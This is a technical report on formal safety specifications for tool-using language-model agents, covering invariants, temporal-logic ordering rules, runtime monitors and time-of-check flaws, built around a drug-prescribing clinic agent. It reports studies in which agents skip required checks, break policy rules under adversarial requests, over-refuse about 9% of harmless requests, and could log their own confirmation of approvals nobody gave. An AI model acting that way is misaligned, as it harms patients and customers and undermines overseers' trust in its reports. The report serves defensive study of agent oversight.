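# Compositional safety specifications for tool-using agents: invariants, ordering rules, access rules and the cost of checking them

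## What a safety specification for an agent says

A safety specification for a software agent is a formal statement of what the agent may and may not do, written so that a program can check it. Computer scientists have written such statements since the 1970s for programs in which several processes run at once. The agents in this report are language models that can look up records, send messages, move money or order drugs, and some of these actions are irreversible. A specification can contain three kinds of rule. An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step, an ordering rule sets which actions must come before or after others, and an access rule determines who may take an action.

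### Agents, tool calls and traces

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding tools and a runtime. Tools are functions the model can call by writing a name and arguments in a fixed format, and the runtime is the ordinary program that carries out the calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, divide the resulting loop into five steps. The runtime passes the prompt to the model and collects its output (infer). If the output contains a tool call, the runtime extracts it (invoke) and runs the tool, which may change data in the outside world (execute). It then appends the tool's result to the model's input (feedback), and the loop starts again. If the output contains no tool call, the runtime returns it to the user as the answer and the run ends (terminate).

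Everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the runtime as a tool call with a definite name, arguments and result, so a log can record a run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as a tuple (name, arguments, result, index). Each tool call is an event, and the ordered list of events from one run is its trace. Rules about authority also need a caller field, which records which agent made the call and for whom.

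Tools also work on data that outlast any single call, such as patient files or a table of dose limits. The state is the values of those data at a given moment. Some rules depend on facts that are not in the calls, so Kamath and colleagues use small read-only functions to fetch a few facts about the state just before each call and add them to the event. In their online shop, one of these functions compares the payment method in a proposed refund with the one on the original order.

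Rules are built from predicates, which are basic yes-or-no facts about a call or the state, such as "this is a call to the refund tool" or "the amount is above the limit on file". Together, the rules in a specification classify every possible trace as allowed or forbidden. Mathematically, a specification is the set of allowed traces, and a run complies if its trace is in that set.

A log of tool calls doesn't include what the agent tells people. An agent can update a database correctly and then misinform the customer about what it did, and rules over tool calls alone will not catch this. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) therefore record the messages as well in *Beyond Task Completion*.

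### The clinic agent

Take an agent that prescribes drugs in a clinic. It has five tools. `get_patient` returns the patient's file and `read_allergies` the recorded allergies. `check_interactions` takes a patient and a drug and looks for dangerous combinations with whatever the patient already takes. `prescribe` issues a prescription, and `notify_pharmacy` passes it on to the pharmacy. Sometimes the agent acts for a nurse, sometimes for a physician. The clinic wants four rules:

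- **R1.** A daily dose never exceeds the drug's limit.
- **R2.** Before prescribing, the agent checks interactions for this patient and this drug.
- **R3.** Only an agent acting for a physician may prescribe.
- **R4.** The agent eventually notifies the pharmacy of every prescription.

The set-up is simple but realistic. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test environment for clinical agents, the tools query health records and create medication orders through the same data standard that commercial record systems support, and the framework logs every call and result. Outside the laboratory, an app from Nolla Health has been choosing and issuing prescriptions for topical acne medicines in Utah since October 5, 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Utah has also authorized a refill service from August AI under limits similar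 to the clinic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an agreement under which the system screens for medication interactions before it authorizes a refill and may not start a new drug or change a dose.

Here is a run of the clinic agent. Suppose the limit on file for amoxicillin, an antibiotic, is 3,000 mg a day.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Acting for | Result |
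|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_patient` | patient 17 | physician | adult, takes lisinopril for blood pressure |
| 2 | `read_allergies` | patient 17 | physician | none recorded |
| 3 | `prescribe` | patient 17, amoxicillin, 1,500 mg a day | physician | prescription 881 issued |
| 4 | `notify_pharmacy` | prescription 881 | physician | received |

The dose is within the limit, the agent acts for a physician, and the pharmacy receives notice of the prescription. Step 3 breaks R2 because no call to `check_interactions` comes before it. The prescription is still correct, because amoxicillin and lisinopril do not interact. The check would have found no problem, and the agent would have issued the same order. The clinic's prescription records after this run therefore match those after a run that included the check. But skipping the check again could harm a later patient who takes warfarin, a blood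 thinner whose effect amoxicillin can strengthen.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct runs on MedAgentBench, a set of simulated health-record tasks, and deleted the laboratory lookup that has to precede an order, leaving the order and the final answer unchanged. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 altered runs. Language models acting as judges could not distinguish them from the originals when shown only the final answer, because the answers were identical. A rule-based checker that examined the steps flagged all 38.

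That perfect score is limited evidence of how well the checker works, because its rules required the lookup that Ghafouri had deleted and the original runs had already passed it. The same checker flagged none of 60 other runs in which the order carried the wrong code for a test, drug or referral. A specification catches only errors that somebody wrote a rule against. For example, a clinic run that never calls `read_allergies` breaks none of the four rules.

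It is harder to say how often agents skip steps on their own. Ghafouri's checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. Cao and colleagues tested customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark with airline and retail tasks, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and the domain. But they counted false statements to customers and neglected requests as well as broken procedures, and they used GPT-5 as the judge. The gap is probably due as much to how violations were defined and judged as to the agents themselves.

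R2 requires a check but sets no condition on the result, so an agent that runs the check, gets a severe warning and prescribes anyway has obeyed the rule. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar but stricter rule for an airline. Before cancelling a reservation, the agent must make a call that looks up whether the passenger has already flown on that reservation, and the call must return that no flight has been flown. Whether the clinic wants the stricter version is a medical question, because physicians sometimes accept a mild interaction. That question is easy to miss when the rule is in English, but whoever writes the formal rule has to answer it.

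### Rules in the prompt

The easy alternative is to put R1 to R4 in the agent's prompt without enforcing them, which helps a lot. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests that another model had written to induce violations, such as a transfer above a permitted amount. The agent made a forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in between 13% and 15% with it. With the policy, the agent also became overcautious and refused about 9% of harmless requests.

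For a drug limit, 13% is still very bad, though these requests were designed to cause trouble. Models also break rules on ordinary requests. A study by He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, on 50 airline tasks with the policy in its prompt and no other safeguard. Its conformance, the share of runs that broke no rule, was 82%. It completed 64% of the tasks, but only 52% without a violation. Models can break straightforward rules too. One shop policy that Kamath and colleagues tested allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card asked for the money on PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, even though the rule was in its instructions.

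*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls safety instructions in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests. The model takes them into account along with everything else in its context, including whatever a user or a malicious document has put there. A specification is instead read by a separate program, which checks each proposed call and the trace so far against it. That program's verdict does not depend on how persuasive the user was. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) works this way, so a rule holds even if the model fails to recognize an attack or disobeys a security prompt.

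This only works for rules that someone can define exactly, as all four of the clinic's rules can be. "Do not flatter the patient" has no obvious predicate, and *From Alignment to Access Control* leaves the enforcement of such fuzzy policies to methods that work only with some probability. Shang and colleagues train a separate model to act as guard because many organizations have a policy in English and no code to match it. They see no reason not to use complete executable checks directly where those exist.

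### Safety and liveness

The four rules differ in when a violation becomes visible, which determines much of what a checker can do with them. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction between safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport separated them because they require different proof techniques.

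Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops as one that repeats its last state forever. A property P is a set of such sequences. Write σ for a whole run, σ[i] for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σ[i]β is outside P for every β.
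- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

If a run violates a safety property, it does so at some step, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Any unfinished run can still go on to satisfy a liveness property. These definitions apply to agents if we replace the program's states with the steps of the agent's trace, together with the state at each step.

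R1 is a safety property because once the agent prescribes too high a dose, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. R3 is one too, since a prescription on a nurse's behalf violates it just as permanently. R2 is also a safety property. It forbids prescribing before the check but doesn't require that the check ever happen, so an agent that never prescribes doesn't have to check anything. In the trace above, step 3 violates R2, and a call to `check_interactions` at step 5 would not undo the violation.

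R4 is a liveness property because any unfinished run can continue in a way that notifies the pharmacy of every outstanding prescription. After step 3, the pharmacy has not been notified of prescription 881, but the rule is not yet broken because step 4 can still notify it. The violation is final only if the run ends after step 3. Alpern and Schneider call this pattern, in which one type of event must eventually lead to another, a leads-to property.

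A program can therefore enforce R1, R2 and R3 by refusing a call, but it can't enforce R4 this way because no single call violates it. He et al. found the same problem with a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A guard that judges one action at a time can stop a write, but it cannot make the later read happen. Their system looks for the missing step in the agent's plan before the run, and again when the agent tries to finish. The clinic could instead set a deadline. "Notify the pharmacy before issuing the next prescription" is a safety property, since the next call to `prescribe` either breaks it or does not. This rule is stricter than R4 in that it forbids the agent to send several notifications together at the end, but looser in that it requires nothing after the last prescription.

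Some rules combine safety and liveness properties. For example, "The agent must check interactions, and must not prescribe until it has" requires that no prescription comes before the check (safety) and that the check eventually happens (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a checker that can handle both kinds can, in principle, handle any property.

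"Safety" in "safety specification" has its everyday meaning, so R4 belongs in the clinic's specification even though it is not a safety property in Lamport's sense. The field also uses "safety property" loosely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), applies the term to any formula in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences, and so includes liveness properties. An agent that does nothing obeys R1 to R4, so obeying the specification is not evidence that an agent is useful to the clinic.

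### Uses of a specification

A developer can apply the same rules before, during or after a run. In the system of He and colleagues, the agent first writes out a plan, and every path through it is checked against the rules before any tool runs. During the run, the system of Kamath and colleagues checks each proposed call against the trace so far, and if the call would break a rule, the model has to generate another. Afterwards, the developer can use the rules to score the finished traces, for instance by the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly and without a violation. Elkoussy and Perez also use the score as a training reward. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to comply with the rules, answer correctly and make calls close to those in a reference run. On procedures it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. They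 argue that using one language for all these purposes keeps evaluation, deployment and training consistent. The drawback is that a mistake in a rule affects all three. If the clinic files the wrong limit for a drug, the monitor allows the overdose, the score counts the run as compliant, and training rewards the model for it.

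## Invariants: conditions that must always hold

R1 limits the daily dose of each drug. It can be written formally in two ways, which allow different runs.

### Conditions on calls and conditions on states

R1 can be a condition on each call, which programmers call a precondition. Let p be a patient, d a drug and x a daily dose in milligrams:

> At every call `prescribe(p, d, x)`: x ≤ limit(d).

It can also be a condition on the state, here the clinic's records at any given moment. Let total(p, d) be the sum of the daily doses in all of p's current prescriptions for d:

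> In every state, for every p and d: total(p, d) ≤ limit(d).

This version is a state invariant. Suppose the agent prescribes 1,500 mg of amoxicillin a day to patient 17 and later adds another 2,000 mg a day. Each call is under the 3,000 mg limit, so each satisfies the precondition. But the patient is now on 3,500 mg a day, which breaks the state invariant.

The two versions can also give different results when the limit changes. If the clinic lowers the limit to 1,000 mg after the first prescription, the records violate the state invariant even though nobody has made another tool call. The first call still satisfied the precondition, because the dose was under the limit at the time. The English wording of R1 fits either version. A physician would probably want the limit to apply to the total dose, since two prescriptions for the same drug add up in the patient.

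A monitor can enforce the precondition with only the proposed call and the table of limits. To enforce the state invariant, it must also work out what the records would be after the call, because once the records violate the invariant, the bad call has already run. For `prescribe`, that gives a new precondition, total(p, d) + x ≤ limit(d). With 1,500 mg already on file, the monitor refuses the order for 2,000 mg.

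### Inductive invariants

Testing can't show that the new precondition keeps every total within its limit, because there is no end to the different runs a language model can produce. A proof by induction can. It treats the system as a set of initial states plus the steps that lead from one state to the next. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which a condition is an inductive invariant if it meets two requirements:

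- Initiation: the condition holds in every initial state.
- Consecution: if the condition holds in a state, it still holds after any step the system can take from there.

The condition then holds in the first state, therefore in the second, and so on for a run of any length. The proof only requires checking one step at a time, so it holds whatever the model does.

For the clinic, initiation means that every patient's total is within the limit before the agent starts, which somebody has to check. If a patient arrives already taking 4,000 mg of amoxicillin a day from another doctor, the proof fails before the agent has done anything. We check consecution one tool at a time. `get_patient`, `read_allergies` and `check_interactions` only read, and `notify_pharmacy` only sends a message, so they don't change any totals or limits. `prescribe` raises one total by x, and its precondition allows the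 call only if the new total is within the limit.

A condition can be true in every state the system reaches and still fail the consecution test. Suppose the clinic's programmers store a remaining allowance, left(p, d), to avoid adding up old prescriptions at every call. The allowance starts at the drug's limit for a patient who takes none of it. The monitor allows `prescribe(p, d, x)` if x ≤ left(p, d), and the tool then subtracts x from the allowance and adds it to the total. No total ever exceeds its limit. But the test also covers states the system never reaches, such as one where the total is 2,500 mg and the allowance is 1,500 mg. That state satisfies "total ≤ 3,000", yet the monitor would allow another 1,500 mg, which would bring the total to 4,000 mg.

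The system can't actually get into that state, because the two numbers always add up to 3,000. The condition "total ≤ limit" doesn't include this fact, though, and consecution has to hold from every state that satisfies the condition, reachable or not. The solution is to put the missing fact in:

> total(p, d) + left(p, d) = limit(d), and left(p, d) ≥ 0.

At the start, the total is 0 and the allowance is 3,000, so their sum is 3,000. An allowed call moves x from the allowance to the total, so the sum stays the same. The allowance can't go below zero, because x was no larger than the allowance before the call. The stronger condition is therefore inductive, and it implies the one the clinic wanted.

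In hardware design, complex properties are often not inductive, so engineers routinely add conditions until they are, according to *Large Lemma Miners* (2025). This work is hard to automate fully because, for most interesting classes of systems, no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable inductive invariant exists (*Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants*, 2020).

The correctness proof for Agent-C (Kamath et al.) needs the same repair. It aims to show that the trace complies with the specification at every step of the agent's loop, but that condition isn't inductive. The trace can comply when the model has written a forbidden call that the runtime hasn't yet logged, and the next step adds that call to the trace. The proof therefore uses the stronger condition that the trace complies and, if a call is waiting to be logged, would still comply with that call added.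 The second half holds because Agent-C only releases a call after a solver has approved it.

### How the checker reads the state

The precondition total(p, d) + x ≤ limit(d) uses two values that aren't in the call, total(p, d) and limit(d). In Agent-C they would come from projection functions, which are read-only functions supplied by the tools' developers. A projection function takes the stored data and the arguments of the proposed call and returns one value. The clinic would need one that looks up a drug's limit and one that adds up a patient's current doses. Agent-C works out from the specification which functions each tool needs. The rules stay the same whether the data are in memory or in a distributed database.

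The shop's rule that refunds go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card is an example. Kamath and colleagues write it as a precondition on the tool that processes returns:

> payment_method_same(order, payment) is true, or payment contains "gift_card".

`payment_method_same` is a projection function. A rule based only on earlier calls might miss the PayPal refund, because the agent may never have looked up how the customer paid.

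Kamath and colleagues call the formula a faithful translation of the policy, but it differs from the policy in two places. The function compares the payment with the last method on the order, which may not be the original one because the shop lets customers change the method while an order is pending. The gift-card half only checks that the identifier contains "gift_card", so a refund to a card that belongs to somebody else or doesn't exist would go through unless the refund tool itself rejected it. Agent-C has another function that tests whether the customer holds a payment method, but its instructions reserve that function for order changes and exchanges. Neither gap affects the correctness proof, which only shows that Agent-C enforces the formula it has.

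### When the chart changes after the check

Agent-C's model of the agent loop also assumes that only the agent's own calls can change the tools' data. That is reasonable for one shop agent on a test database, but it doesn't hold in a clinic, where nurses, physicians and laboratories all write to the same charts.

Suppose the agent calls `check_interactions` for patient 17 and amoxicillin, and the tool finds no interactions. While the model is composing the order, a cardiologist adds warfarin to the chart. The agent then prescribes amoxicillin and notifies the pharmacy. This trace obeys all four rules. R2 requires a check before the prescription, and the agent made one, but it used a drug list that didn't yet include warfarin.

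R1 can fail in a much shorter gap. The monitor reads a total of 0 mg and approves 1,500 mg, but just before `prescribe` runs, another physician orders 2,000 mg. The patient ends up on 3,500 mg. The induction proof doesn't cover this case because it considers only steps taken by the agent's tools. The physician's order also changes the state, and no precondition applied to it.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and they have studied it in operating systems since at least the 1990s. Much less work covers agents, and a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on the problem. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), examined by hand the correct sequence of calls for 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks. In 56 of the tasks, a later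 call relied on data that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. The study counted opportunities for error and did not measure how often the data would really change.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built web pages that changed while an agent was deciding what to do, and tested ten open-source browser agents on these and on some real websites. All ten failed on at least one type of change. One task was to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent looked at the page but before it clicked. Agents that identified buttons by name instead of by screen position often coped with pop-ups and shifting layouts, but they still failed when prices changed. The clinic agent has a similar problem, since it names the patient and the drug exactly but can't see that the chart has changed.

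One remedy is to shorten the gap. Jiang and colleagues record changes to the web page while the model is running and cancel the action if they find any, which cuts the gap from seconds to the order of a hundred milliseconds. They can't get it to zero, because an outside program has no standard way to freeze a page. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tools into single tools, so that the model no longer runs between the check and the action. In a simulated Slack workspace, this reduced the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

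A clinic that controls its own database can close the gap completely. The database gives each chart a version number that goes up with every edit. `check_interactions` returns this number, and the agent passes it to `prescribe`. `prescribe` then compares it with the current number and writes the prescription in a single transaction, while the database blocks other edits to that chart. If the numbers differ, the order fails and the agent has to check again. `prescribe` has to make the comparison itself, because a monitor that compared the numbers and then released the call would leave a small gap between those two steps.

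### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Preconditions don't need a solver or a proof to be useful. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, built a simple rule language around them. Their system plugs into LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and each rule names an event that triggers it, a list of predicates to check, and a response. R1 would look like this:

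```
rule @dose_limit
trigger prescribe
check
    dose_above_limit
enforce
    stop
end
```

The predicates describe the forbidden case, so the agent violates a rule when all of them are true. As an invariant, this rule requires `dose_above_limit` to be false whenever the agent is about to prescribe. A rule with two predicates forbids only their combination, so a developer who wants to forbid each of them separately writes two rules. Since AgentSpec also allows "not", a set of rules can express any logical combination of predicates about a single event.

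The predicates let a rule block an action in some cases and allow it in others. One rule that Wang and colleagues wrote for a household robot stops it from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet. The robot can still water a houseplant but can't pour water on a laptop.

A trigger can be an action that is about to run, a change in the state, or the agent's attempt to finish. AgentSpec can respond by stopping the run, asking the user, carrying out a preset action, or making the model reconsider. The choice affects what the rule guarantees. Using `stop` prevents the overdose. If AgentSpec asks the user instead, the order goes ahead when the user approves, so R1 guarantees only that a person has agreed to every exception. Some clinics may prefer that, because physicians sometimes have a good reason to exceed a standard limit. Preset actions can help with R4,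 which can't be enforced by blocking actions. When the agent tries to finish, a rule can check for prescriptions that the pharmacy doesn't know about and call `notify_pharmacy`.

The language has no operators for "before" and "after". In the formal definition, a predicate about an action depends only on that action and the current state. This state comes from what the agent has observed, so it may be older than what is in the database. But predicates are implemented as Python functions that can receive the whole run so far. A developer could write one called `interactions_not_checked` that searches the run for the right call, and R2 would then fit the format. The ordering would then be in the Python code, so someone reading the rule would see only the predicate's name, and a program that looks for contradictions between rules would have to analyze the code too.

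### Turning R2 into an invariant

R2 seems to be out of reach for a state invariant. The clinic's prescription records are the same after a run with the interaction check as after a run without it, so no condition on those records can distinguish the two. The way around this is to add something to the state that does differ. Let `checked` be a set of patient–drug pairs that is empty at the start of a run. Each successful call to `check_interactions(p, d)` adds the pair (p, d). R2 then becomes a precondition:

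> At every call `prescribe(p, d, x)`: (p, d) is in `checked`.

In the example run, `checked` is still empty at step 3, so the call breaks the rule. The rule can also be stated as a condition on the state, that every pair the agent has prescribed in this run is in `checked`. This condition is inductive because both sets start empty, checks only add pairs to `checked`, and `prescribe` adds a pair to the prescribed set only if `checked` already contains it.

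`checked` is a history variable, which records what has happened without affecting what happens next. Researchers have used such variables in proofs since at least the 1970s, sometimes calling them "ghost variables". Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, give exact conditions for adding one to a specification in TLA+, Lamport's specification language. The new variable gets an initial value, and every action sets the variable's next value from the existing variables and the new variable's old value. Nothing else in the specification changes. Hiding the new variable then gives a specification equivalent to the original. Lamport and Merz also mention that a rule like R2, which requires one action to come before another, becomes an invariant once a history variable records the actions.

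A proof can use a history variable without anyone building it into the real system, but a monitor has to store it. Once the monitor refuses calls based on what is in `checked`, the variable affects the run, so it becomes part of the clinic's software and can have bugs.

It also needs a lot of bookkeeping. The monitor has to keep a set of pairs because, with a simpler yes-or-no flag, a check for one patient would allow prescriptions for all the others. The developer then has to decide when to remove a pair. For example, if a patient starts taking warfarin, the old checks should lapse, so every tool that edits medication has to remove that patient's pairs. Edits by people have to trigger the same removal, or the monitor will go on accepting outdated checks.

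The rule is also harder to read, because "(p, d) is in `checked`" expresses R2 only if code attached to a different tool fills the set correctly. If the clinic adds a tool that checks several drugs at once and the developer forgets to make it update `checked`, the monitor will block valid prescriptions.

The shop's policy requires the customer's explicit approval before the agent changes an order, but none of the existing tools recorded approvals. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only leaves an entry in the trace. The agent makes this call itself, so an entry can appear even if the customer never approved the change.

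### Whether invariants are enough

With history variables, invariants can express any safety property. In the extreme case, one variable stores the entire trace. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, so the property is equivalent to the invariant "the trace so far contains no violation". This is little help in practice, because somebody still has to define "violation" in a notation that people can read and check. R3 doesn't need a history variable, since a precondition on the caller is enough.

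R4 can't be expressed this way. Let `pending` be the set of prescriptions that the pharmacy hasn't been notified of. The condition "`pending` is always empty" is too strict, because it fails as soon as the agent prescribes anything. Any weaker condition would have to allow every unfinished run, since each could still go on to obey R4, and so it would also allow runs that never notify the pharmacy. Partly for this reason, Lamport and Merz keep liveness as a separate part of the specification and add history variables only to the safety part.

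Agents allow a partial substitute, because the runtime can detect when a run is about to end. The clinic can forbid the agent to finish while `pending` contains anything. Similarly, when the model in Agent-C tries to end the run, a solver checks whether the trace may stop there, and if not, the run ends with an error. The proof that runs comply covers only those that end without an error. If the clinic agent stopped after issuing prescription 881, the error would alert the clinic, but somebody would still have to call the pharmacy.

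## Ordering rules in temporal logic

The set `checked` turned R2 into an invariant, but a developer had to write the code that fills and empties the set. Temporal logic expresses the order of the calls in the rule, so a program can derive the bookkeeping from it.

### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a specification language for concurrent programs. Many such programs never stop, so the original logic describes infinite sequences, whereas agent runs end. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi examined what the same formulas mean on finite sequences, a version they call LTLf.

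The smallest formulas are predicates about a single call, such as prescribe ("this is a call to the prescribing tool"). Larger formulas combine them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (implies) and two temporal operators, next and until. Number the calls in a trace from 1 to n. Each formula is then true or false at each position i:

- A predicate is true at i if it is true of call i.
- X φ ("next") is true at i if i < n and φ is true at i + 1.
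- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if there is a j with i ≤ j ≤ n such that ψ is true at j and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. Three abbreviations make the notation readable:

- F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, so φ is true now or later.
- G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ, so φ is true from now to the end.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. It works like until, except that ψ never has to happen.

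R4 becomes G(prescribe → F notify): whenever the agent prescribes, it notifies the pharmacy then or later.

X φ is always false at the last call of a trace, because there is no next call. Some rules therefore need a weak next, written ¬X¬φ, which is true at the last call and otherwise means the same as X φ. Nested operators can also change meaning on a finite trace. G F φ means that φ recurs forever on an infinite sequence, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that φ is true at the last position. A developer who translates "always eventually notify the pharmacy" as G F notify therefore gets a rule about the final call. That rule accepts a run that issues two prescriptions and reports only one, provided the report comes last, and it rejects a run that reports every prescription and then looks up another patient. R4 avoids this problem because an implication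 separates its two operators.

Rules for agents often look backwards, from a risky call to whatever should have come first. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) adds operators for the past, which mirror those for the future:

- Y φ ("yesterday") is true at i if i > 1 and φ is true at i − 1.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true at i if there is a j ≤ i such that ψ is true at j and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i.
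- O φ ("once") stands for true S φ, so φ is true now or was true earlier.

Past operators don't extend what the logic can express. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) notes that a version with only past operators has the same expressive power as LTLf, but that translating formulas between the two takes a lot of computation. The developer's initial choice of form therefore matters.

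Some ordering rules can't be expressed in LTLf. It has exactly the power of first-order logic over the positions of a trace, which can express that one position comes before another but not that a position is even. For example, no LTLf formula can require a pharmacist's signature on every even-numbered prescription in a run while leaving it optional on the others. De Giacomo and Vardi make such rules expressible by adding regular expressions to the logic.

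### R2 as a formula and as a monitor

With "once", R2 is short:

> G(prescribe → O check)

There is also a version that uses only the future, "no prescribing until a check":

> ¬prescribe W check

The two formulas are equivalent. If a trace contains no check, both forbid every prescription. If it contains a check, let j be the position of the first one. The past formula requires a check at or before every prescription, so no prescription can come before j, and the weak-until formula requires the same.

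Small changes to these formulas produce different rules. The formula ¬prescribe U check uses the ordinary until, which also requires the check to happen, so a run in which the agent only looks up a patient's file would break it. The formula G(check → F prescribe), which follows the word order of "check, then prescribe", requires the agent to prescribe after every check, even one that found a dangerous interaction. It also permits prescriptions with no check.

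A monitor for R2 has little to remember. O check is true at a position if check is true there or if O check was true one position earlier, so one bit is enough, however long the run gets. In general, as *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) explains, every LTLf formula has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The automaton for R2 has a state "unchecked", where it starts, and a state "checked", which it enters at the first check and never leaves. A prescription in the unchecked state leads to a third state, "violated", with no way out. A monitor that refuses bad calls never enters this third state, so it runs on two. Here it is on the clinic's earlier run, with the agent correcting itself after the refusal:

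| Proposed call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_patient` | unchecked | allow | unchecked |
| `read_allergies` | unchecked | allow | unchecked |
| `prescribe` | unchecked | refuse | unchecked |
| `check_interactions` | unchecked | allow | checked |
| `prescribe` | checked | allow | checked |
| `notify_pharmacy` | checked | allow | checked |

The refused call never runs, so it doesn't enter the trace. "Since" works similarly. The formula φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one call ago. A program can build a monitor for any formula about the past from such one-step updates, storing one bit for each temporal operator in the formula.

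### Hard cases for R2

The short formula misses several ways of prescribing dangerously, and each needs a stronger version.

**The check was for somebody else.** An agent that checks amoxicillin for patient 17 and then prescribes it to patient 23 satisfies G(prescribe → O check). The predicates need arguments, and the rule has to hold for every patient p, drug d and dose x:

> G ∀p, d, x (prescribe(p, d, x) → O check(p, d))

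This is first-order LTL, because it quantifies over data as well as time. The monitor now needs one bit for each pair of patient and drug. Together these bits represent the same set `checked` as before, now derived from the formula. The rule compares exact names. If the agent checks "amoxicillin" and prescribes "Amoxil", a brand of the same drug, the monitor blocks a harmless order, so the tools should use standard drug codes.

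**One check covers ten prescriptions.** Once the agent has checked amoxicillin for patient 17, the formula lets it prescribe amoxicillin to that patient as often as it likes. To make each check good for one prescription, the clinic can write:

> G ∀p, d, x (prescribe(p, d, x) → Y(¬prescribed(p, d) S check(p, d)))

Here prescribed(p, d) is true of any call that prescribes d to p, at whatever dose. The rule requires that, just before the new prescription, the agent has not prescribed the drug to this patient since the last check. Without the Y, "no prescription since the check" would be false every time, because the new call is itself a prescription.

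**The medication list changed after the check.** Let changed(p) be true of any event that alters patient p's medication list. A check then counts only if nothing has changed since:

> G ∀p, d, x (prescribe(p, d, x) → Y(¬changed(p) S check(p, d)))

The agent's prescriptions change the list too, so they belong in changed(p). Including them makes the single-use rule redundant and prevents a mistake that the earlier versions allow. Suppose the agent checks warfarin for patient 17, checks amoxicillin for patient 17, and then prescribes both. The chart contained neither drug during either check, so the agent never compared the two. The formula with changed(p) forbids the second prescription until the agent has checked again.

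A cardiologist's edit is harder, because the agent's trace doesn't record it. The clinic can add such edits to the trace as events, or it can use the version number that its database gives each chart. In the second case the rule requires an earlier check that returned the chart's current version, and it needs only "once":

> G ∀p, d, x, v (prescribe(p, d, x) ∧ version(p) = v → O(check(p, d) ∧ returned(v)))

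If neither is available, a time limit at least restricts how old a check can be, though a change within that limit still goes unnoticed. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) attaches time intervals to the operators, so that O with the interval from 0 to 30 minutes means "within the last half hour".

**The check returned a warning.** Let clear(p, d) be true of a check that reports no interaction, and warned(p, d) of one that reports an interaction. Replacing check(p, d) with clear(p, d) in the first quantified formula looks sufficient, but an old result can then override a new one. If the agent gets a clear result, checks again an hour later, gets a warning and prescribes anyway, O clear(p, d) is still true. The latest result has to count. Together with the condition on the medication list, the rule becomes:

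> G ∀p, d, x (prescribe(p, d, x) → Y((¬changed(p) ∧ ¬warned(p, d)) S clear(p, d)))

The monitor sets a pair's bit when a check returns clear and erases it when the patient's list changes or a check returns a warning. A check that times out returns neither, so it doesn't permit a prescription. If the clinic's rule had instead required "a check that did not return a warning", a timeout would have permitted one.

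To let physicians accept mild interactions, the clinic would add an exception, for example "or the physician has approved this drug for this patient since the warning".

### Ready-made templates

Most ordering rules take one of a few forms, so developers rarely have to start from nothing. In the late 1990s Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected the forms that kept recurring in published specifications into a catalog of patterns, including absence, existence, precedence and response. DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, offers a similar set of templates, each with an LTLf formula behind it. Elkoussy and Perez name it as the direct motivation for the language of AgentLTL. Six of its templates cover much of what a clinic needs:

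| Template | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | G(b → O a) | Check at some point before prescribing |
| Alternate precedence | G(b → Y(¬b S a)) | A new check for every prescription |
| Chain precedence | G(b → Y a) | Check in the call immediately before prescribing |
| Response | G(a → F b) | Notify the pharmacy at some point after prescribing |
| Alternate response | G(a → X(¬a U b)) | Notify before prescribing again |
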